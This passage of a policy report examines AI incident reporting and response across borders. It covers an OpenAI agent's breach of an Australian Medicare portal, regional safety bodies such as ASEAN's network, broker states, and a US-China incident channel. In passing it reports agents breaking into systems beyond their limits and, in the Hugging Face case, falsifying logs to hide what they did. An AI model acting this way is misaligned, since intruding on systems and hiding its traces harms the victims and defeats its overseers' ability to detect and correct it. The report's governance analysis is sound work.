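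A named contact would have shortened the last nine days. If OpenAI had written to ASD, the cyber agency would have known five days sooner. The AI Safety Institute, the Australian body with the most relevant expertise, came up only when a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it. The aide thought the institute should be told soon because "we will get asked when they were advised". By then Services Australia's security chief had been treating the breach as a conventional cyber incident for five days.

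Countries could also shorten the delay without linking their regimes, by requiring foreign developers to report to them directly. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government may also propose AI safety legislation in 2027, which could include a direct reporting requirement for foreign developers. A large country that can withhold something developers want may find this simpler than waiting for the US government to pass on a report. A small country may find the requirement hard to enforce. If every country required its own report, a developer with victims in 40 countries would have to handle 40 forms and deadlines when its engineers are busiest.

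Voluntary practice has improved in the meantime. KBC reports that OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, after it introduced live monitoring of training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. Public anger in Australia probably contributed to both changes, and it is unclear whether a less prominent victim would get the same treatment.

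A link would also have to deal with governments' own wish to keep incidents secret. Services Australia's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without the government's consent. An agency has good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but if the same agent had entered similar portals in other countries, Australia's secrecy would have delayed repairs there.

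### Acting on a report

Reporting was the main problem in the Medicare case, because the agent had stopped long before anyone looked for it. Australia only had to close the portal, check its logs and question OpenAI. A live incident would demand much more, because the powers needed to stop an agent often lie in different countries and other governments may have potential victims to warn. Somebody would have to coordinate the response within hours.

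Cybersecurity response teams have the most practice at linking incident reporting and response across borders. Gomez and colleagues describe how the EU's national teams share technical signs of an attack, while EU-CyCLONe coordinates governments when an incident affects two or more member states. These teams could help with an AI agent that breaks into networks. They would be less useful if pricing programs in several countries learned to keep prices high together, since that would involve no network failure or intruder.

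Even a network failure can fall outside what such teams expect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technical coordination worked well, but the teams' procedures mainly assume an attacker, and this failure came from a supplier that all the victims trusted. A fault in a widely used AI model could spread similarly.

Outside cybersecurity, the EU has gone furthest in linking incident reporting and response. Under the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU, the AI Office can investigate the systems it supervises, and can restrict them in a national market or withdraw them from it after notifying the authority there. National authorities must help with inspections on their territory. This linkage includes exchanging confidential results and comes close to joint response, although the powers concern products on the European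 market and were not designed for emergencies.

Incident reporting fits the prediction that links form first and deepest within regions, but the testing arrangements did not. Britain's closest testing ties are across the Atlantic, whereas the strongest duties to share incident reports are between neighbours inside the EU. The regime complex account predicts such a split, because testing and incident handling need different powers. Common product law explains the European arrangement better than geographic distance does.

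Few arrangements link incident reporting and response between regions. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, but it doesn't oblige either side to act. Gomez and colleagues find that binding international arrangements were not designed for AI, while those designed for AI lack thresholds and procedures. Nuclear accidents have had an early-notification convention since 1986, and disease outbreaks have the World Health Organization, with an office in each country that must be reachable. There is no equivalent body for an official to contact on learning that an AI agent is loose in another region.

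An AI incident may spread too fast for governments to coordinate a response, even if officials know whom to call. During the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another briefly erased almost $1 trillion from American share prices within about 15 minutes. Stock exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far. Harm can spread between AI agents just as fast, while cross-border coordination takes hours or days. Governments that want to respond together would therefore have to agree in advance on what a developer or host should stop as soon as a partner raises the alarm, and on who pays if the alarm is false.

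## Regional organisations and the states that connect them

Neighbouring countries could share the work of AI safety by letting one regional body test models, receive incident reports and deal with other regions on their behalf. This would require far fewer links than having every state deal directly with every other. It works only if the regional bodies can act for their members, and in late 2026 only the EU has a body that can. South-East Asia has a voluntary network that is still being formed, the African Union has a strategy, and Latin America has no regional framework.

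### Four regions

| | European Union | ASEAN | African Union | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | One AI Act binds all 27 members | Voluntary guides and a voluntary network | A continental strategy with no binding AI rules | Ministerial declarations only |
| Staff and secretariat | The AI Office, with more than 100 staff | A secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur | No AI safety body | None |
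| Testing | The AI Office can test general-purpose models | A testing programme with no known published results | None, though Kenya takes part in the Network's exercises | None |
| Incident handling | Developers report to the AI Office or national authorities | No AI procedure, but a regional cyber response team | No AI procedure, but some national cyber teams | No AI procedure, but cyber teams exchange warnings |
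| Outside partners | Members of the Network, where the EU has its own seat | Japan and China, among others | Mostly ties between single governments or companies | Mostly ties between single governments |

The EU comes closest to acting as a unit. Its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse to cooperate. A foreign government that wants to exchange confidential findings about these models can negotiate with the EU instead of with 27 member states. The EU also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in its own name in September 2024.

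EU member states still handle some AI safety matters themselves. France has a separate seat in the Network, and Germany made its own joint statement with Britain. The AI Act doesn't cover national security, so a member state's intelligence service that discovers a model can help hackers may have no duty to tell the AI Office. An outside partner could end up dealing with Brussels on regulation and with a national capital on intelligence.

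The African Union has 55 members but far less AI safety capacity to draw on. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured. Several countries had computer incident response teams, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute. The paper proposes an African institute, an annual forum under the AU, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The AU has a binding convention on cybersecurity and data protection, but it took effect only in 2023, nine years after its adoption, when the fifteenth member ratified it. A treaty on AI incidents adopted now would take effect in the mid-2030s if ratification took as long.

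Kenya is the only African member of the Network. It had no dedicated safety institute when it joined, although the Network is a group of such institutes, and nobody has authorised it to speak for the other 54 AU members. The United States, which launched the Network, had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally five months before the first meeting. That fits the prediction that regions link up through great powers, although Kenya's large technology sector may explain the invitation just as well.

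Foreign companies also connect Africa to other regions. Segun and colleagues describe Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati company, and worry that such investments weaken African control over AI. The investments could also give African governments jurisdiction over the servers, and so give others a reason to contact them during an incident.

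Latin American ministers signed declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, but did not set up a body to test models or receive reports. No Latin American government belongs to the Network. Peru passed a national AI law in 2023, and Brazil's Senate approved a much broader bill in December 2024, so rules are developing country by country. Government cyber teams in the region exchange warnings through the Organization of American States, which also includes the United States and Canada. South American states rarely fight each other, so regional security theory predicts that they would trust one another enough to link their AI safety regimes. However, they have few testing arrangements to link yet, so their case provides little evidence for or against the theory.

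### What ASEAN's safety network has done

ASEAN adopted its guide to AI governance in February 2024. In January 2025 its digital ministers approved an expanded guide and a roadmap, according to a speech by ASEAN's secretary-general (Kao 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). At the same meeting, the ministers endorsed Malaysia's proposal for an AI safety network. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* describes the feasibility study and consultations that Malaysia then led.

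ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten participating states. The list omits Timor-Leste, which became ASEAN's eleventh member at the same summit.

The network is voluntary and non-binding, and it cannot require developers to provide models or members to submit reports. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* says the network is meant to support two existing groups, the senior digital officials and the working group on AI governance, by pooling expertise and promoting good practice.

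Progress since the declaration has been slow. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) still described the launch as a future event. A month later Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). By November 2026 the network had apparently published no joint test, incident procedure or list of staff. It may still have been active, since ASEAN officials do much of their work in closed meetings. Its known work reaches the contact step on the six-step scale, and the guides provide the start of a common vocabulary.

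ASEAN governments accept binding rules on other digital subjects. In July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general said at China's main AI conference that members had finished negotiating a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). Daily Tribune's *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (2026) reports that the agreement should produce common rules on data and digital payments. Small exporters can see the benefit of those rules immediately, whereas a shared procedure for reporting incidents helps only after something goes wrong, and the first report may embarrass the government that sends it.

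At their November 2026 summit in Manila, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on helping small businesses use AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. The declaration encourages members to strengthen voluntary governance frameworks, but safety was not the main AI subject at this summit either. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, lists its priorities as wider use of AI and easier movement of data between countries.

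Differences in capacity also hold the network back. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports uneven digital development and institutional capacity across the region. Singapore has run tests for the Network since 2024, while Malaysia announced an institute only in 2026. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* lists the institute's tasks as safety assessments, testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The Malaysian government hopes the institute will make the country a regional hub, a role Singapore already partly fills.

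Singapore is a nearly ideal case for deciding between regional security theory and the regime complex account, because its neighbours are friendly but have little testing capacity. Its known joint tests have been with distant partners in the Network, and there is no public sign of comparable tests with Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. So far, capability explains Singapore's choice of partners better than geography does. The new Malaysian institute will make the comparison fairer by giving Singapore a neighbour that can run the same tests.

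### Japan and China as partners

ASEAN deals with several outside powers at the same time, and its most detailed commitments on AI safety are with Japan. In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement*, adopted in Hanoi on 15 January 2026, the two sides' digital ministers agreed to work on benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. A separate partnership programme, attached to the ASEAN network, focuses on training.

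The ministers also agreed to map ASEAN's expanded guide onto the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries drew up in 2023 under Japanese leadership. Mapping means comparing the two texts to find which clauses match. A developer that already follows one could then see what it still had to do under the other, which would make the rules interoperable but would not yet link the regimes.

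Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced a further Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership in Manila on 17 November 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). She spoke of finding solutions to new weaknesses that AI creates but named no test, budget or incident procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts AI security under training and capacity building in its earlier AI initiative with ASEAN, so the new partnership may also begin with courses for officials.

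Both sides have reasons for the relationship that have little to do with testing. Japan's minister Yoshimasa Hayashi said after the January meeting that South-East Asian governments want AI that works in their languages and makes them less dependent on foreign systems. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that Japan agreed to help Cambodia develop a Khmer language model. Japan gets customers for its companies and a stronger position against China, whose growing technological strength worries the Japanese government, according to 오 in *日, 아세안과 AI·양자기술 공동개발...'브리지 아시아' 구상 추진*. ASEAN would still depend on a foreign partner under this arrangement, but one that tailors its systems to local needs.

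China's cooperation with ASEAN focuses more on using AI. A China-ASEAN centre for AI cooperation in Nanning, the capital of China's Guangxi region, is part of a plan for companies to do research in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, assemble products in Guangxi and sell them in South-East Asia. The centre promotes AI applications and does not test models for governments. China gains customers and influence over the standards they adopt, while ASEAN members gain investment, inexpensive models and more bargaining power with other suppliers.

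These contacts do cover governance. 24 часа's *Експерти от Китай и АСЕАН обсъдиха глобалното управление на изкуствения интелект*, which drew on Chinese state media, reports that more than 100 people from China and ASEAN countries discussed AI ethics, cybersecurity and standards in Kuala Lumpur. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026), published the day before Takaichi's announcement, reports that Malaysia asked for more work with China on governance frameworks and safeguards. The request suggests that cooperation with China on safeguards was less advanced than the commitments with Japan.

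Whether these ties cross a regional boundary depends on where one draws it. Buzan and Wæver argued in 2003 that North-East and South-East Asia had merged into a single East Asian security complex. On their map, ASEAN's agreements with Japan and China are links within one region, where their theory predicts that Japan would make offers in response to Chinese competition. If ASEAN is treated as a separate region, the same agreements support the prediction that great powers connect regions. Buzan and Wæver's map is the safer choice because they drew it long before anyone tested AI models.

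Japan and South Korea are a clearer case because they are neighbours. Their AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The South Koreans presented their methods for attacking models with images and other material as well as text. By then the two countries had both belonged to the Network, which spans five continents, for almost two years. They had worked together in that wider group before holding a technical workshop of their own, which is the opposite of the order the first prediction implies.

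### A cyber team for AI incidents

ASEAN already has a regional body that could handle some AI incidents. The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team opened a physical centre in Singapore in October 2024. It passes warnings between national cyber teams and helps them train together, but each national team still responds to incidents in its own country.

Suppose a test agent escapes its limits and enters government websites in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam over one month. Each national team sees a single minor intrusion. If all three send technical traces to the regional team, its staff could notice that the traces match and warn the other members. That would help with one weakness in AI incident reporting, the failure to notice that small events belong to a pattern.

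The regional team has no authority over developers, and the developer in this example would probably be American. Someone would still need to contact the company or the US government, persuade it to look for the agent and pass on its reply. The team could also do little about harm that leaves no trace on a network, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The AI safety network could supply the missing expertise. Its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and the cyber team is in Singapore, so the two would need a procedure for working together.

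Japan could support this arrangement. The two sides had held 19 meetings on cyber policy by late 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, and their joint exercises continue. The Hanoi statement extends existing cybersecurity training to AI. Adding AI incidents to an existing exercise would cost much less than creating a new warning system and would show which governments know whom to call.

### Do different rules reach the same result?

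*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) argues that regions might not need similar institutions if their different rules had similar effects. The study covers 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model first sorted passages by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, before mapping the connections between themes.

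Turobov and colleagues found that all four regional organisations they studied prioritised the same ten themes but often chose different methods for the same problem. They call this "functional equivalence". On biased AI systems, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new products, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. They conclude that governments can make different systems work together without adopting a single set of rules, and that training and peer support can partly take the place of the penalties used elsewhere.

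The ten themes are subjects such as the digital economy, education, work, gender equality and climate policy. None is model testing or incident handling, and the documents end before ASEAN announced its safety network, so they don't show whether the claim holds for AI testing. If it did, linkage would be much easier, because a government could accept a foreign procedure that looked nothing like its own as long as both caught the same dangerous models.

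Documents are also better evidence of what governments promise than of what they do. To find out whether two methods reduce bias equally, a researcher would have to test comparable systems in each region, such as ones that approve loans, and measure whom they wrongly refuse. Turobov and colleagues compared texts, so their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the organisations recognise similar problems. They write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, although they also describe its approach as relying on voluntary standards. Whether the safeguards are mandatory would be decisive for a government considering recognising an ASEAN test.

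Agreement among the four organisations is also less surprising because their members overlap. Seven ASEAN states belong to APEC, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. The same officials may have carried the same phrases from one meeting to the next. Turobov and colleagues are more convincing when they describe ASEAN as engaging with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates. ASEAN's simultaneous dealings with Japan and China fit that description well.

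### The case for go-between states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* presents Singapore, South Korea and India as brokers because great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI. Washington and Beijing can't inspect each other's unreleased models, and each has reasons to exaggerate how safe its own models are or to conceal what they can do. A state that both trust could examine a model and report what it found without revealing the developer's secrets.

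The value of such a report depends on how often the go-between approves unsafe models. Let *p* be the chance, before any report, that a rival's model is safe. The go-between approves a share *a* of safe models and a share *b* of unsafe ones. After an approval, the chance that the model is safe is *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 50 per cent and a is 90 per cent. If careful testing keeps b down to 20 per cent, an approval raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent. If the go-between sees only a public version and the developer's own paperwork, b might be 80 per cent, and an approval raises the chance only to about 53 per cent. Political pressure can also weaken an approval, even when the go-between tests well. If the rival suspects that the go-between would approve half of all unsafe models, an approval raises the chance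 only to about 64 per cent. A go-between therefore needs both access and independence, because losing either raises b.

Carrying messages requires much less of a state. Switzerland has passed messages between the United States and Iran since 1980 without having to judge whether they were true. During an AI incident, a state could do the same for two governments that had stopped speaking, provided both trusted it to deliver messages quickly and intact.

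### What the go-betweens have done

Singapore has done the most to bring the United States and China together on AI safety research. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where scientists from American and Chinese institutions, among others, drew up a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. It has also led joint tests in the Network, which does not include China. Singapore therefore has contacts in both countries and knows methods that a Chinese evaluator could use, but there is no public evidence that it has passed a confidential test result between them.

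South Korea used the summit it hosted in May 2024 to secure a common commitment from sixteen AI developers, including the large American ones and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. The promise was voluntary, and South Korea had no means of checking whether the companies kept it. Still, Zhipu and the American companies accepted the same text, which the Network could not have achieved with its own members.

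India hosted a later summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. India's size and independent foreign policy make it credible to governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing. It is less well placed than Singapore or South Korea for technical work, because it is outside the Network and its institute depends on partner universities. Beijing also seems unlikely to accept an Indian judgment on a Chinese model, given the two countries' long-running border dispute.

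All three have acted as hosts far more than as messengers or examiners. Hosting is still useful because two rivals can agree on a definition or a test method at a meeting that neither had to organise. On the six-step scale, the go-betweens have helped with contact and common vocabulary and have begun work on shared methods. The United States and China arranged their channel for AI incidents directly with each other.

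### The problem of access

The three states can certify little as go-betweens if they cannot examine the most advanced models. None of them hosts the leading developers, and their institutes generally get access to an American model before release only if the company agrees and the US government doesn't object. Even Britain, a close American ally, lost access for a time in autumn 2026.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so evaluators in Singapore can download and test them freely. American evaluators can do the same, so the United States has little reason to ask Singapore for test results. A certificate from an intermediary country would be most valuable for an unreleased or closed model, but its evaluators are least likely to get access to those models. South Korea has ambitious AI companies of its own and could test their models, but the United States and China are not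 in dispute over them.

Developers could offer limited access by running an evaluator's tests on their own computers and returning the results and logs, which would let them keep the weights in-house. The evaluator would still have to trust that the company had run the right model with the right safeguards. Singapore or South Korea could try the procedure on a published model, where everyone could check the results, before asking a company to accept it for a secret one.

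South Korea may also be able to link the American and Chinese regimes, because its AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. The risk assessments that developers submit to the science ministry could in time include both American and Chinese models, and neither government could easily get that information from the other. However, developers would write the assessments themselves, and a company might withdraw a model from South Korea if it thought the ministry would pass its secrets to a competitor's government. South Korea would need the consent of the companies, and probably of their governments, before it could share much.

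## The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. No other pair of governments has stronger reasons to avoid linking their regimes. Their companies train most of the leading models, each treats the other as its main competitor, and they don't have the shared common law, alliances or long friendships that support closer links between other countries. By late November neither government had published rules for using the channel.

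### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese turned the discussion to American export controls on advanced chips. No second round followed under President Biden. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, because neither can inspect the other's nuclear command systems.

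Talks on AI revived around the Beijing summit of May 2026. Officials tied the renewed interest to alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the summer, a break-in at Hugging Face involving agents built on OpenAI models gave both governments a second reason to talk. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

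The two governments opened the new AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed it under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue jointly, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met in Washington.

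This arrangement is convenient because the trade negotiators already meet often and have their leaders' attention. It also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. Export controls intruded on a meeting about AI in 2024, and in 2026 the people who negotiate over tariffs and chips also handle AI incidents. The arrangement survived an early test on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Trump and Xi still met three days later.

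### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments published separate accounts of what their presidents agreed in Washington on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passage announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a further exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), announces a China-US AI dialogue, a next round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents.

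The White House and Chinese accounts are nearly identical in substance, and both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but they differ on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese release kept "artificial intelligence".

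The American term "superintelligence" (SI) now covers all AI, but not everyone knows this. A Chinese duty officer who knows the word from scientific writing might reasonably take an "SI incident" to require a system smarter than people. That reading would exclude the agents that caused trouble in 2026. The difference is unlikely to stop an urgent call, but the two governments use different words for the technology and still have to do most of the work of defining an incident.

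### The November meetings

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he confirmed that the two governments had agreed on a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which goes beyond what either government announced in September.

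Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

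The next day Bessent claimed a more specific result. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That would extend the nuclear understanding of 2024 to conventional war. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that American officials have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike.

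The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. United Daily News reported that the two governments had set that round for 27 November. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. There appears to be no public confirmation that the round took place, and neither government has announced a decision from it.

### What the two sides have not settled

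*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, gives one reason for the lack of detail. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time was very short in September, so the governments left specific questions for November. Most are still open.

| Question | Public position | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bessent refers to "serious incidents" and the Chinese release to AI-related ones | Whether misuse, stolen models and near misses count |
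| Threshold | None | How much harm justifies an alert, and who decides |
| Deadline | Bessent wants prompt warnings | Any limit in hours or days |
| Staffing | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider dialogue | Who answers an alert, and whether they are available at night |
| Content | None | What the sender must disclose and what the receiver may do with it |
| Duties after an alert | None | Whether anyone must reply, investigate or stop the system |

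Specialists disagree about what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal the way it entered Australia's, the breach would have fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

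A high reporting threshold spares officials from handling many minor alerts, but it could leave the channel unused for years, and the first real message would then go to people who had never handled one. A low threshold gives both sides practice, but it also requires each government to admit many small failures to its main competitor, which neither will want to do.

Another gap is which country should warn the other about an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes Bessent's idea as prompt warnings from either side about serious incidents involving "its models". Suppose a Texan company downloads a Chinese model with public weights, builds an agent on it and loses control of the agent, which then gets into the systems of a bank in Shanghai. The model is Chinese, but only American authorities can reach the company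 and its servers. A rule based on where the system runs would make the United States responsible for the warning and would be easier to apply in a hurry.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, because silence could make it look like an attack. It has no reason to report its own attack, although it might warn the other side about criminals operating from its territory. Sisson also told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The channel may therefore need a technical desk for ordinary cases and a fast route to the leaders for a few others.

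The Chinese post proposes rules on which events to report, how fast and with what information, and some consequence for a government that fails to comply. The United States is unlikely to accept such a consequence. Trump said in Shenzhen that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to watch it".

### Whether company reporting must come first

Triolo argues that both governments would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. The Medicare breach supports this argument, because OpenAI was slow to discover it and had no federal duty to report it. If a similar breach had happened in China, American officials might have had no information to send to Beijing, even with a perfect channel.

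Others think regular contact is useful before there is much to report. Kelly and colleagues call for a "habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, though he thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

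Triolo is right about warnings, but a channel can also carry questions, which depend much less on company reporting. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The operator must report a serious intrusion to Chinese authorities within an hour of noticing it, so they might know about it long before American officials do. A Chinese official could send the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved and ask whether an American developer recognises them. American officials could then call the few companies that train the most capable agents. Under current federal rules, they could not force a company to answer, but an embarrassed developer would probably prefer to cooperate.

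In the other direction, US officials would have to reach Chinese companies through a Chinese authority. Several share responsibility for AI, so US officials would need to know which one had the power to get an answer from a company. This is a smaller task than creating matching laws in both countries, and the two sides could start immediately.

### What an alert would prove

An alert does not help much if the recipient assumes it is a lie. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A message calling it an accident would offer little assurance, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

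The message is more convincing if the sender gives up something an attacker would want to keep. The sender could name affected systems that the victim has not yet found, give the addresses the agent is operating from, or cut the agent off and let the victim see the traffic stop. The message is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices anything, since such a warning would spoil a real attack.

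Evidence of this kind is risky to share. If the agent got in through an unknown software flaw, a full explanation would expose a flaw that a rival's hackers could use elsewhere. It may also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A first alert could leave out the method and give only the time, the systems reached, whether the agent is still active and whom to call.

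Logs may not establish what happened, even when both governments are honest. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their logs, so a developer could unknowingly hand over false records. Comparing the developer's logs with those of the cloud provider and the victim would be more reliable, because it would be harder for an agent to alter all three.

### Lessons from older lines

The direct line between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, shows how such a channel can help in a crisis. It was a teleprinter link because written text leaves less room for error than a hurried conversation through interpreters, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate.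 Without that message, Moscow might have taken the flights for an intervention in the war. LaRoche's problem is similar, although the Soviet Union could not have watched an AI agent the way it could watch aircraft.

Leaders on both sides used the line because they feared a misunderstanding more than talking, and because it connected them directly to the people who could order a response. Both sides knew it worked because it was tested often.

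The United States and China have had less success with their own Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998 to help their forces avoid dangerous encounters at sea. In August 2022 China cancelled the agreement's meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings did not resume until April 2024. China could easily cancel them to show displeasure because missing a meeting caused no immediate harm.

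Those talks have since recovered. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers met under the agreement in May and again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The September release also included a promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would need to know whether to use these military contacts or the new AI channel.

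The AI channel serves some of the same purpose as the *Liberty* message, but it is part of the kind of political arrangement that made the maritime meetings easy to cancel. A trade truce between the two countries comes up for renewal in January 2027, and a government angry about tariffs could suspend the whole dialogue. As a precaution, the two governments could separate the ministers' meetings from the duty officers' work, so that the officers would keep answering alerts and exchanging a weekly test message even if ministers stopped meeting during a dispute. They could agree on this before they agree on what counts as an incident.

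### Unofficial expert talks

Scientists and former officials from both countries have discussed these questions for years in track-two talks, where participants do not negotiate for their governments. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Venice in September 2024, its participants proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. The two governments took up a small part of that proposal two years later, though the timing alone does not show that the scientists prompted them to do so.

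These meetings suit subjects that are awkward for governments. An expert can suggest a threshold, hear the other side's objections and withdraw it without anyone having made a concession. Participants can also work through invented incidents, such as the Texan agent in the Shanghai bank, to see where their assumptions differ. The Chinese post on the November agenda draws on conversations with core participants in track-two talks and mentions third-party organisations that travel between the two countries, so Chinese officials have at least some access to what the experts discuss.

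Experts cannot put a duty officer on a telephone, order a company to open its logs or promise that their government will not retaliate. Some of the Chinese participants work at institutions close to the state, which makes them better at passing messages but less free to speak for themselves.

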